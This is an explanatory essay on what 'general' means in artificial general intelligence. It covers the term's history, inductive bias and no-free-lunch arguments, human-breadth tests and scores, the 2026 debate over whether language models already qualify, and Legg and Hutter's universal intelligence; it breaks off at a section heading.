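# Two Meanings of "General" in Artificial General Intelligence: Human-Like Breadth or Freedom from Bias

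## Where the term AGI came from, and what "general" and "bias" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for artificial intelligence that can handle, or learn to handle, about as wide a range of tasks as a human can. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of thing, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. Researchers have used the term AGI widely since the early 2000s, and companies now spend enormous sums trying to build it, but there is still no agreed meaning of "general". Most people take the human range of abilities as the standard. A stricter reading requires intelligence that is equally good at every kind of problem. Critics reply that no powerful system could meet this standard, because anything that learns from limited experience has to make assumptions about what it will encounter next. Computer scientists call these assumptions biases, a technical use of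 the word that differs from the everyday one.

### A name for an unfashionable goal

The founders of AI research in the 1950s aimed to build machines with broad, human-like intelligence. This proved far harder than they expected, and by the end of the century most of their successors had turned to specialised programs. Researchers who kept the original aim lost standing. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the collection that gave the field its name, complained of being treated as though they were building a perpetual motion machine. Goertzel, who did the most to spread the term AGI, told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that people considered anyone who talked about real thinking machines "a nutcase".

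Goertzel explained the name more fully in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He had privately called the subject "real AI" and used "Real AI" as his working title for the collection. He thought it too provocative, since narrow AI is also real, so around 2002 he emailed friends to ask for a better name. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel felt the phrase lacked pizzazz but took it because nothing better came up.

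Goertzel had already decided against "strong AI", the term that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) explained that its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to the people behind systems like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He added that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis they associate with John Searle, about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

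A workshop followed in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and annual conferences began in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that at the workshop he realised how many researchers had been working on such projects in secret. He kept the meetings open to every method, because earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one favoured approach. Researchers with different methods needed a shared name for their goal but could accept a vague one, which may partly explain why the definition stayed so loose.

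### Two ideas under one word

Some years after choosing the name, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had used it before him. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) feared an arms race in which factories able to run and copy themselves would let rival states build up their arsenals very quickly. He saw two ways to create such factories, molecular manufacturing and "advanced artificial general intelligence". By the latter he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could do almost any job in industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. Gubrud judged such systems by whether they could do human work, so they need not be conscious, resemble a brain or have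 any ability that their work does not require.

Five years later, the AI developer Peter Voss defined general intelligence differently in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter for Goertzel's collection. He defined it as the domain-independent skills that allow a system to acquire knowledge and skills in a wide range of domains, or "the ability to learn anything (in principle)". That phrase doesn't mention people, but his evidence that a general system can learn every specialised skill was that humans do: "human intelligence is the proof!" This evidence covers only the skills people have acquired, while his claim was about all possible skills.

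The book itself shifts between the two meanings in the same way. In their preface, Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems its makers did not know about when they built it. They conceded that the term was not fully well defined. A variety of problems is far fewer than all problems, and it need not match the variety humans can solve. They rejected the rival label "human-level intelligence" because people are good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes the label hard to apply to a machine with a quite different design. They pointed instead to the mathematics of Marcus Hutter for a formal statement of the ultimate goal. Hutter later worked with Legg to define universal intelligence, a measure of success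 over all computable environments. Yet in the introduction, after remarking that human intelligence is "not all that general", they asked that an AGI which roughly emulates it solve problems without restriction to any domain, "in the same sense that a human can". This requirement combines two standards that, by the editors' own account, conflict.

It helps to give each idea its own name. On the human-breadth definition, AGI is a system that can do, or learn to do, about as wide a range of tasks as humans can. In the strong sense, general intelligence is intelligence that favours no domain of problems over another. (The strong sense has nothing to do with Searle's "strong AI", which concerns minds and not breadth.)

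Voss's phrase falls somewhere between the two. A system that can learn anything in principle might still take an afternoon to learn faces and a decade to learn knot theory, and such a system favours faces. Goertzel and Pennachin described people in a similar way. They said people are general in principle, but are quick where evolution has supplied special circuitry, as for vision or social life, and depend on slow, cumbersome tools such as mathematics for much else. Voss also saw a trade-off between generality and performance on a single task. He wrote that if Deep Blue's designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness, it would not have become chess champion, other things being equal.

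### Why a learner needs a bias

The objection to the strong sense starts from an observation about learning in computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Suppose someone moves to a new town and wants to know when the recycling lorry comes. In her first month it comes on the first and third Tuesdays but not on the second or fourth. The month has a fifth Tuesday, and she has to decide whether to put the bin out.

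The answer is yes if the lorry runs every other week and no if it runs on the first and third Tuesdays of each month. Both rules fit everything she has seen, so she cannot tell from her observations which is right. Most people would still favour one, perhaps because it seems simpler or because their last town used it.

Suppose instead that she has no such preferences and only crosses out schedules that her observations contradict. If any pattern of visits is allowed, a ten-week calendar has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible schedules. Four observations eliminate all but 2⁶ = 64 of them. The lorry comes on the fifth Tuesday in 32 of those and doesn't come in the other 32. Whatever she sees that day eliminates half of them, and the 32 that remain split sixteen to sixteen over the sixth Tuesday. The remaining schedules always split evenly over every week she has not yet seen, so she never has grounds for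 a forecast, even with a complete record of the past.

Mitchell argued that a learner that only rules out hypotheses contradicted by the data has no basis for predicting an unseen case, and in practice does no better than a table of the cases it has already seen. To do better, it must prefer some of the remaining hypotheses to others, or exclude some from the start. Mitchell called whatever guides such a choice a bias. By his definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote, a bias is anything that leads a learner to pick one general rule rather than another, apart from the requirement that the rule fit every case it has seen. Researchers now usually call this inductive bias, where induction means the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Gordon and desJardins treated selecting a good bias as itself a critical task for an intelligent system. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s later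 generalized Mitchell's observation, using performance averaged evenly over every possible problem.

Inductive bias is easily confused with prejudice and cognitive bias. Prejudice against a group of people is a moral failing or an injustice, whereas a learner needs an inductive bias to learn anything. The two can overlap, since a learner may generalise from a skewed set of examples to an unfair rule about people, but the newcomer's hunch about fortnightly collections wrongs nobody. Psychologists speak of cognitive biases when people depart in a consistent way from some standard of good reasoning, for example by judging an event likely because a vivid instance comes to mind. That usage presupposes a correct answer, but the evidence about the lorry so far doesn't determine one. The newcomer needs a bias to give any answer, and whether it serves her well depends on how the town runs its lorries.

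An inductive bias that helps with one subject and not with others is a domain bias. If the newcomer knows that councils tend to shift collections after a public holiday, she will do better with bins but no better with chess or French verbs. A preference for simpler rules is also an inductive bias, but she can use it for bins, grammar and the motion of the planets. Mitchell's observation establishes that a learner needs some inductive bias, but it does not by itself establish that the learner needs a domain bias, which is the only kind that obviously conflicts with the strong sense. People who say that "learning requires bias, so nothing is general" often overlook this distinction.

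### Doing, learning and doing well

The literature is also ambiguous about whether "general" describes the skills a system has or the skills it can learn. A person who cannot fly a plane may be able to learn, and a machine's current skills can likewise differ from those it could acquire. Gubrud cared about which jobs a machine could take over. Voss thought general intelligence was the capacity to gain knowledge and skills and improve them, rather than a large stock of them. He thought much of the effort then going into huge hand-built databases of knowledge would prove wasted, because a system that could learn would fill and update its own. A library of ten thousand unchangeable expert programs, one for each human occupation, might pass Gubrud's test, but it would have no general intelligence by Voss's because it could not learn a new occupation.

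People still disagree over this difference. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, looking at the range of tasks, argues in Musser's article that AGI arrived with the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text), because people could ask them to do an open-ended set of things beyond what they had directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, looks at how much experience a system needs to cover those tasks. He objects in the same article that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.

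Tests differ in a similar way. Some mostly sample what a system can already do, while ARC-AGI-3 puts it into unfamiliar interactive environments, without instructions in ordinary language, and leaves it to work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. This is good evidence that the model can learn during the test, at least in environments of this type. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

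Breadth also differs from level of performance. A pocket calculator far outdoes any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Musser observes that the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Voss's prototype aimed only at roughly the ability of an animal, and he put generality on a continuum from hard-wired responses through the flexibility of a dog to human learning. Goertzel has also proposed a formal definition that separates how general a system's intelligence is from how much intelligence it has. Many people now conflate the two and use AGI to mean a machine that surpasses humans, which was earlier called superintelligence. The human-breadth definition concerns the range of tasks, and a system could match the human range while doing most things badly. A full version of the definition would also have to state how well the system must do the tasks, and compared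 with whom, but that is a separate choice.

### What a definition is for

Pei Wang, a computer scientist who has worked on AGI since before it had the name, thinks the answer to which reading is correct depends on the kind of definition. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people currently use a word, from a working definition, which states how a researcher proposes to use it. Surveys and statistics can show that a dictionary definition is mistaken, but they can't refute a working definition, which is closer to a decision about what to build. He remarks that the dictionary definition of "AI" is whatever AI researchers have been doing, which may help a journal editor decide which papers to accept but would throw a research project into chaos.

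Some working definitions are better than others. To compare them, Wang borrows four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up before defining probability: the new concept should be similar to the ordinary one, exact, fruitful and simple. For intelligence, Wang takes similarity to mean that a definition must cover a normal human being but must not depend so heavily on human peculiarities that it arbitrarily excludes other minds. Exactness rules out defining intelligence through equally unclear words like "thinking" or "consciousness". Fruitfulness sets a working definition apart from a dictionary one. A fruitful definition should give researchers a clear goal, show which features of the human case they may ignore, and help with problems they already have. The requirements can conflict, and Wang admits that researchers weigh them subjectively. In his chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's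 volume, he describes working definitions of intelligence as better or "not-so-good" rather than right or wrong.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society pointed out that neither of them named a definition or a test. Without one, a listener cannot tell whether they were reporting a discovery about the machine or choosing how to use the word.

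Wang's approach also changes what the argument from bias can show. If no real machine could be general in the strong sense, that sense would be a poor target for an engineering project, but it would not be false, because it was never a description of existing machines. It might still be useful as an ideal to compare real systems against, just as physicists use a frictionless surface that nobody expects to build.

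## The case for defining AGI by human-like breadth

The human-breadth definition starts from the observation that people learn far more kinds of things than other animals do, which is true whether or not perfect generality is possible. Its defenders take humans, the only species known to have broad intelligence, as the standard and ask when a machine will match their range.

### What people can learn and chimpanzees cannot

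The reference page *general intelligence*, originally on the site Arbital and now on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, yet they are far better at learning an enormous variety of subjects. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb of supports inside it. People have also discovered special relativity and built skyscrapers, though evolution cannot have prepared them for tasks their ancestors never faced. Human brains must therefore have something chimpanzee brains lack that lets people learn subjects for which they have no instincts, a capacity the page calls general intelligence.

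The argument leaves open whether the capacity is one new mechanism or several improvements that happen to work well together. A definition that named a mechanism would fail if the theory behind it turned out to be false, but any theory would still have to explain the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements.

On this view "general" is a comparative word, like "tall". People learn to walk much more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the easier problem, so they favour some domains over others. No possible machine does best at everything. Suppose someone scrambles a long random string with a cryptographic hash, a function that is easy to compute and, if it is secure, infeasible to reverse. A trivial program that stores the original string can output it immediately, but no mind that could fit in the physical universe could recover it without getting the answer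 from that program. One mind can still be more general than another, as humans are more general than chimpanzees.

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case by treating generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could play chess but not draughts. AlphaGo, which later beat the best human players at Go, used more flexible methods. A variant of its algorithm broke records in chess and excelled at Atari games, though it still couldn't drive to a shop to buy milk. One can rank the two systems by generality without a perfectly general one to compare them with. Yudkowsky and Soares would call a mind more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they admit that they cannot say how to count environments and that no mature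 formal theory of generality exists.

They advise judging a mind by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. In their illustration, Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorises the way to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps help lay out the streets of another town. Beth can use what she learned for tasks she hadn't thought of when she learned it.

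The LessWrong page offers a reason to think that many human skills share an underlying capacity of this sort. Humans outdo other primates at commanding ships, forging metal and fighting with spears. That would be a strange coincidence if the three skills involved no common mental work, even though an ancient Greek would have seen little in common between them. This is a good argument that some common core exists, but weaker evidence about how far it extends. The page gives examples at both extremes. A machine that can drive blue cars can almost certainly drive red ones, whereas programs became superhuman at Go without any general intelligence.

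The comparison with chimpanzees also does not establish that the human level is special. A machine might learn very widely but lack the support that evolution gave people for throwing stones and outwitting rivals, which would make it general but weaker than a person. Another might become more general than people by rewriting its own code to add specialised routines for programming, a task humans have to do with brains that evolved on the savanna. The page therefore advises against treating AGI as a synonym for human-level AI. The human-breadth definition goes further than this argument by setting the threshold at the human range. That choice needs a separate defence, which is mainly practical, since humans are the only clear example available and people can check whether a machine does what they do.

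### From a cup of coffee to a job

Muehlhauser collected four tests for AGI in *What is AGI?* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He first described a system he wanted the tests to exclude, a "Kludge AI" that combined the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Individual people have uneven abilities too, as he pointed out, but the kludge might be unable to handle an unfamiliar problem or use in one domain what it had learned in another.

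His tests run from what seemed to him the easiest to the hardest:

- **The Turing test**, in the version for which Hugh Loebner offered $100,000. A program has to convince half the judges that it is human in a free conversation of about 30 minutes that includes sound and images.
- **The coffee test**, from Goertzel and colleagues. A robot enters an average American house and works out how to make coffee, which includes finding the machine and the coffee.
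- **The robot college student**, also Goertzel's. A robot enrols at a university, attends classes as humans do and earns a degree.
- **The employment test**, from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. Machines must be able to do the economically important jobs that people do. Muehlhauser suggested giving them the vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a lorry driver's licence.

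Muehlhauser leaned towards the employment test but warned against confidence in any of the tests. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue later played superb chess but could do nothing else. Muehlhauser suspected that in the 1960s he would have taken a driverless car for AGI, yet Google's cars relied on detailed, pre-made maps of almost every road. Engineers can often find a shortcut to a single task, even a hard one, that doesn't use the general ability a person would. Such shortcuts are less likely to work for a long and varied list of tasks, which is one reason to prefer the employment test.

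### Scoring a machine against an educated adult

Later definitions added grades. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that rate performance separately from breadth. A general system is "emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. It is "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. They rated ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals as emerging. The scheme let people discuss progress without arguing over a single threshold for AGI, but it did not specify which tasks to test.

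*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied a list of tasks and defined AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill in using them. It took its account of those abilities from psychometrics, the study of mental tests. For over a century, psychologists have given people batteries of tests and analysed which scores rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory organises the results into a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the AI debate about general intelligence had drawn little on this literature.

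Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and weighted them equally, so that no single ability could dominate the total score. They specified tasks for each, many adapted from human tests, and graded two OpenAI models.

| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
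| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring a hidden rule, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting the odd one out, rotating a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
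| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Those three areas are the ones in which a model gains most from large amounts of training data. Both models scored zero for storing new memories because they could not stably retain what they had learned from recent experience. Users got round this by pasting everything relevant, even a whole codebase, into the context window, the text a model can process at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the scores don't describe current systems, though *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*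 (2026) was still using the frontier scores from the table in November 2026.

Combining the ten scores differently would change the result. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 51. Leaving memory storage out would raise it to 63, and multiplying the scores instead of adding them would reduce it to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits multiplication better than addition. They concede that a system could score 90% despite a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

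*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the method with taking its list of abilities from an established theory that the proponents of an AGI definition cannot revise. But the proponents still decide how to adapt the human tests, how to weight and combine the results, and what kinds of memory a machine may use. The choice about memory can matter a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, an adapter that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning raised the model's score to nearly 100%.

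The list is also a poor match for the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, because psychologists found these abilities by studying how people differ from one another. An ability that all healthy people had to the same degree would produce no differences in their scores, so the analysis would miss it even if it were exactly what chimpanzees lack. The LessWrong page makes a similar point about the general factor in human test scores. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay in the air, and can ignore why some pigeons fly better than others. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by including many tasks that almost anyone can do, such as remembering what they discussed yesterday, but their list may still leave out part of what makes humans general.

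### The claim that current models already qualify

Four months after that paper, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that large language models are already AGI. They begin with a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They assume that humans are generally intelligent and set aside the opposite view, held by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, then so do current models.

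Much of their case rejects requirements that they think people impose only on machines. Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, lists four: perfection, since even experts have gaps in their own fields; mastery of every cognitive task, which no individual has; a mind that works like a human's; and greater than human ability, which would be superintelligence. The comment uses examples to reject further conditions. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so a mind does not need much control of a body. The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers, spoke only when consulted, so intelligence does not require goals of one's own.

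After setting these aside, they look for evidence at three levels. The Turing-test level requires adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans. The expert level requires gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, but they do not demand this of machines because very few people make such discoveries. They think models have reached the first two levels. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and argue, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that people infer intelligence in one another from behaviour and should treat machines the same way.

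Several critics rejected that last step. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Daily Nous article, imagined an enormous look-up table that stored a suitable reply to every possible input. The table could pass any typed test without being intelligent at all, so it matters how a system produces its answers. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argued that language models work by statistically optimising their predictions, and that this known mechanism explains their behaviour without appeal to intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced the claim to functionalism, a theory that identifies mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of.

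These replies mainly concern the word "intelligence". They have less force against the claim of breadth, because knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text does not show which tasks it can do. Maudlin's table does expose a gap in the informal definition, which mentions only the tasks a system can do. The table already contains every answer and learns nothing, so it would fail a definition that also required a system to be able to acquire skills its makers did not supply.

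In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute that models have such breadth. (Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*.) They argue that high scores on standard tests are weak evidence of how a system copes with novelty, partly because developers train models on material that resembles the tests. They cite a study in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident ratings. If a model fails when the question changes slightly, it was never competent at the task as people understand it, and its apparent breadth is misleading.

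They also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening a term that originally meant flexible competence across many environments. They are only partly right about the history, since Voss meant something like that but Gubrud was thinking of AI that could replace human workers.

### Easy questions and reliable answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, provides evidence relevant to both sides of this dispute. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had played down AI's mathematical results as solutions to isolated problems, some of them merely obscure. Kelly and colleagues give prominent examples of AI progress, including a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The formalization is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Kelly and colleagues then ask why frontier models still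 struggle with tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture.

Their exam has 544 questions in 20 categories, grouped into families of one original and three close variants. Each original had to test a single skill and be easy to explain and to solve without expertise. An advanced model's failure on it also had to look absurd. Five models from early 2026 then tried each original four times, and it was kept only if they made at least one error. Because the originals were chosen this way, the exam cannot show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

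Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score on this stricter measure, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Some fall was inevitable, because a system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. People make mistakes too, and the exam's standard for an elementary task is that a majority of humans can complete it, not that everyone can do so repeatedly.

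How much this counts against Chen and colleagues depends on whether being able to do a task means succeeding occasionally or reliably. If occasional success is enough, the best models can do everything in the exam. But in ordinary speech, a person who can count mugs gets the number right nearly every time, and by that standard the models have gaps that most people don't. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helps much less there than it does with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Vision was already a weak point for GPT-5 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

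### Which human is the standard

Critics of the human-breadth definition ask whether it means the breadth of one person or of humanity. Imagine a country with a thousand occupations, each with an exam, where every adult has trained for one. The average adult can pass one exam, but the population can pass all thousand. A machine that passed fifty would be far broader than any one adult, though still far narrower than the population.

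The definitions already described differ in whose abilities they use as the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues use one well-educated adult and explicitly reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's skills, but a score of 100% requires mastery of everything on their list, which is more than a college degree implies. Nilsson's test draws on the whole workforce, and Muehlhauser called it a bit unfair because he doubted that any single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, asks for a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so current AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, think the answer could be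 yes or no, and usually avoid the term AGI for that reason.

Defenders can reply that vague words are often useful. Nobody can name the day chess programs reached human level, but they had certainly reached it by the time they could easily beat the world champion. Defenders can also narrow the choice by comparing what people could learn instead of what they already know. Muehlhauser thought that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the vocational exams if they had a lifetime to train for each. The citizens of the imaginary country differ mostly in which exam they studied for, so judging them by what they could learn largely closes the gap between one adult and the whole population. Differences in talent remain, so anyone who announces that AGI has arrived should say whether they are comparing it with typical or exceptional people.

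Chen and colleagues reached a very different verdict from Hendrycks and colleagues, even though both compare machines with individuals. They differ over whether a system may lack abilities that nearly everyone has. Chen and colleagues rightly say that no individual can do everything, but most people who would fail an olympiad can still remember what happened yesterday. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, defends their view by likening language models to patients with neurological deficits, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome. He does not think that such deficits stop a person from being generally intelligent. His point is fair about what the patient already knows and can work out, but less convincing about learning, which the memory loss impairs.

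### Whether a list of abilities measures learning

A fixed list has another weakness, as the AI researcher François Chollet has argued. With enough training data, developers can make a system good at known tasks, so a high score doesn't necessarily show that it can learn new ones. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, only the tests of on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage directly measure how a system handles novel problems or retains new information, and together they make up a fifth of the score. A system could reach 80% without either ability, much like Alice if she had memorised a very large number of routes.

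Hendrycks and colleagues define tasks in general terms instead of relying on a fixed set of questions, and they advise examiners to rephrase questions or substitute similar ones in case a company has trained its model on the test. These precautions help to catch memorised answers, but they do not show how a system would cope with a kind of task that is not on the list.

People also judge how well someone can learn by what that person already knows. A woman who speaks six languages can probably pick up a seventh. That inference works because all humans have limited time and experience, so someone who knows a lot must have learned efficiently. It is much weaker for a model trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. Chen and colleagues answer that efficiency is irrelevant, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a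 year. The two do play chess equally well, but if both now take up Go, most people would bet on the one who learned faster. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees was meant to capture this kind of difference.

The human-breadth definition can accommodate the objection because it covers both the tasks a system can already do and those it can learn. A suitable test would use new tasks chosen after training ended, give the machine and human volunteers the same amount of practice, and compare their progress across many subjects. The published lists are better evidence of the skills a system has than of the range it could acquire.

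### Abilities that people lack

A human standard may also ignore abilities that humans lack. Chen and colleagues use the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently, to show that humans are not universal either. Bennett calls the human-level standard intuitive but anthropocentric, and considers it a weak criterion because it can be quantified in so many ways. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the usual scale from narrow AI through roughly human-level AGI to superintelligence. On that scale, a system that succeeds only in a narrow range counts as subhuman even if it excels there.

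The definition sets a minimum, so defenders can easily accommodate a machine that has the whole human range and other abilities besides. They can describe the extra abilities separately. A mind that learns a vast number of things, few of them human tasks, is a harder case. It might navigate by smell, coordinate a thousand limbs and design molecules by feel, but never learn to follow a story. It would seem to count as general under the argument from chimpanzees, since it learns widely without having instincts for each subject, but it would score low on a checklist of human abilities.

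Even the existing checklists apply the human standard inconsistently. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body shows an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story objected at Daily Nous that their own definition of AGI relies on the cognitive tasks humans can do, some of which involve movement. Chen and colleagues therefore need either a reason to exclude those tasks or a standard other than what humans can do.

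A definition could avoid this problem by requiring a range of tasks as wide as the human one, without requiring the same tasks. This would admit the mind with a thousand limbs and better fit the comparative meaning of "general". But comparing the widths of two ranges that barely overlap requires some way of counting tasks, and the count cannot simply begin with the things people do.

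## The case for a strong sense that favours no domain

The human-breadth definition has no good way to compare people with minds that mostly do things people can't. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without reference to people. Their formula scores any agent by how well it does across every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. It is the best-known attempt to make the strong sense of general intelligence precise, but it has difficulty specifying what it means to favour no domain.

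### One scale for very different minds

Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. Ordinary intelligence tests can't supply one. An IQ score compares a person with other people, and a machine might outperform all of them by many orders of magnitude. Arithmetic and rote memory, which once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a computer.

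Psychologists who study animals already face a similar problem. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a tester who relies on sight may underrate them. It is also unclear what a good score should predict. School results give some check on a child's test, but if the equivalent check for animals were the number of offspring, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on Earth. Psychologists write separate tests for children and adults, but a separate test for each kind of mind would leave no way to compare scores between tests.

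Legg and Hutter looked instead for what experts' definitions of intelligence have in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which doesn't mention people, senses or bodies. The difficulty is that any overall score across a "wide range" depends on how much each environment counts. A scale that counted mazes heavily and conversation lightly would favour agents that are good at mazes.

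### Three meanings of "no bias"

Most literally, intelligence without bias could mean that every possible problem counts equally. The no-free-lunch theorems use this standard, under which no learner does better than any other. Critics of general intelligence rely on this standard more than supporters do. Bruce Edmonds, for example, argued from one of the theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally.

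Proponents of the strong sense allow only a preference for simplicity. Ray Solomonoff worked out the underlying idea in 1964. His simplicity prior gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more weight to those with shorter programs. This preference is an inductive bias, but it doesn't obviously favour any domain.

Other writers consider a system free of bias if it could learn anything computable given unlimited time, memory and data, even if it learned some subjects far faster than others. Voss's "ability to learn anything (in principle)" comes close to this view, and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn anything learnable.

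No computer program can learn to predict every computable sequence, even if it only has to succeed eventually. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a short proof for programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. For any such program, we can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts after seeing the earlier digits. The program gets every digit wrong, yet the sequence is computable because anyone with a copy of the program can generate it. A second program that generates the sequence this way can predict it perfectly.

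The proof allows the predictor unlimited time, storage and data, so extra resources don't help. Predicting with probabilities doesn't help either, because one can always make the next digit the one the predictor considers less likely. Legg also proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself, so no short, elegant program can be a very powerful predictor. The proof doesn't rule out Solomonoff's method, which learns every computable sequence, but only because no computer can carry that method out.

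### From a number sequence to a formula

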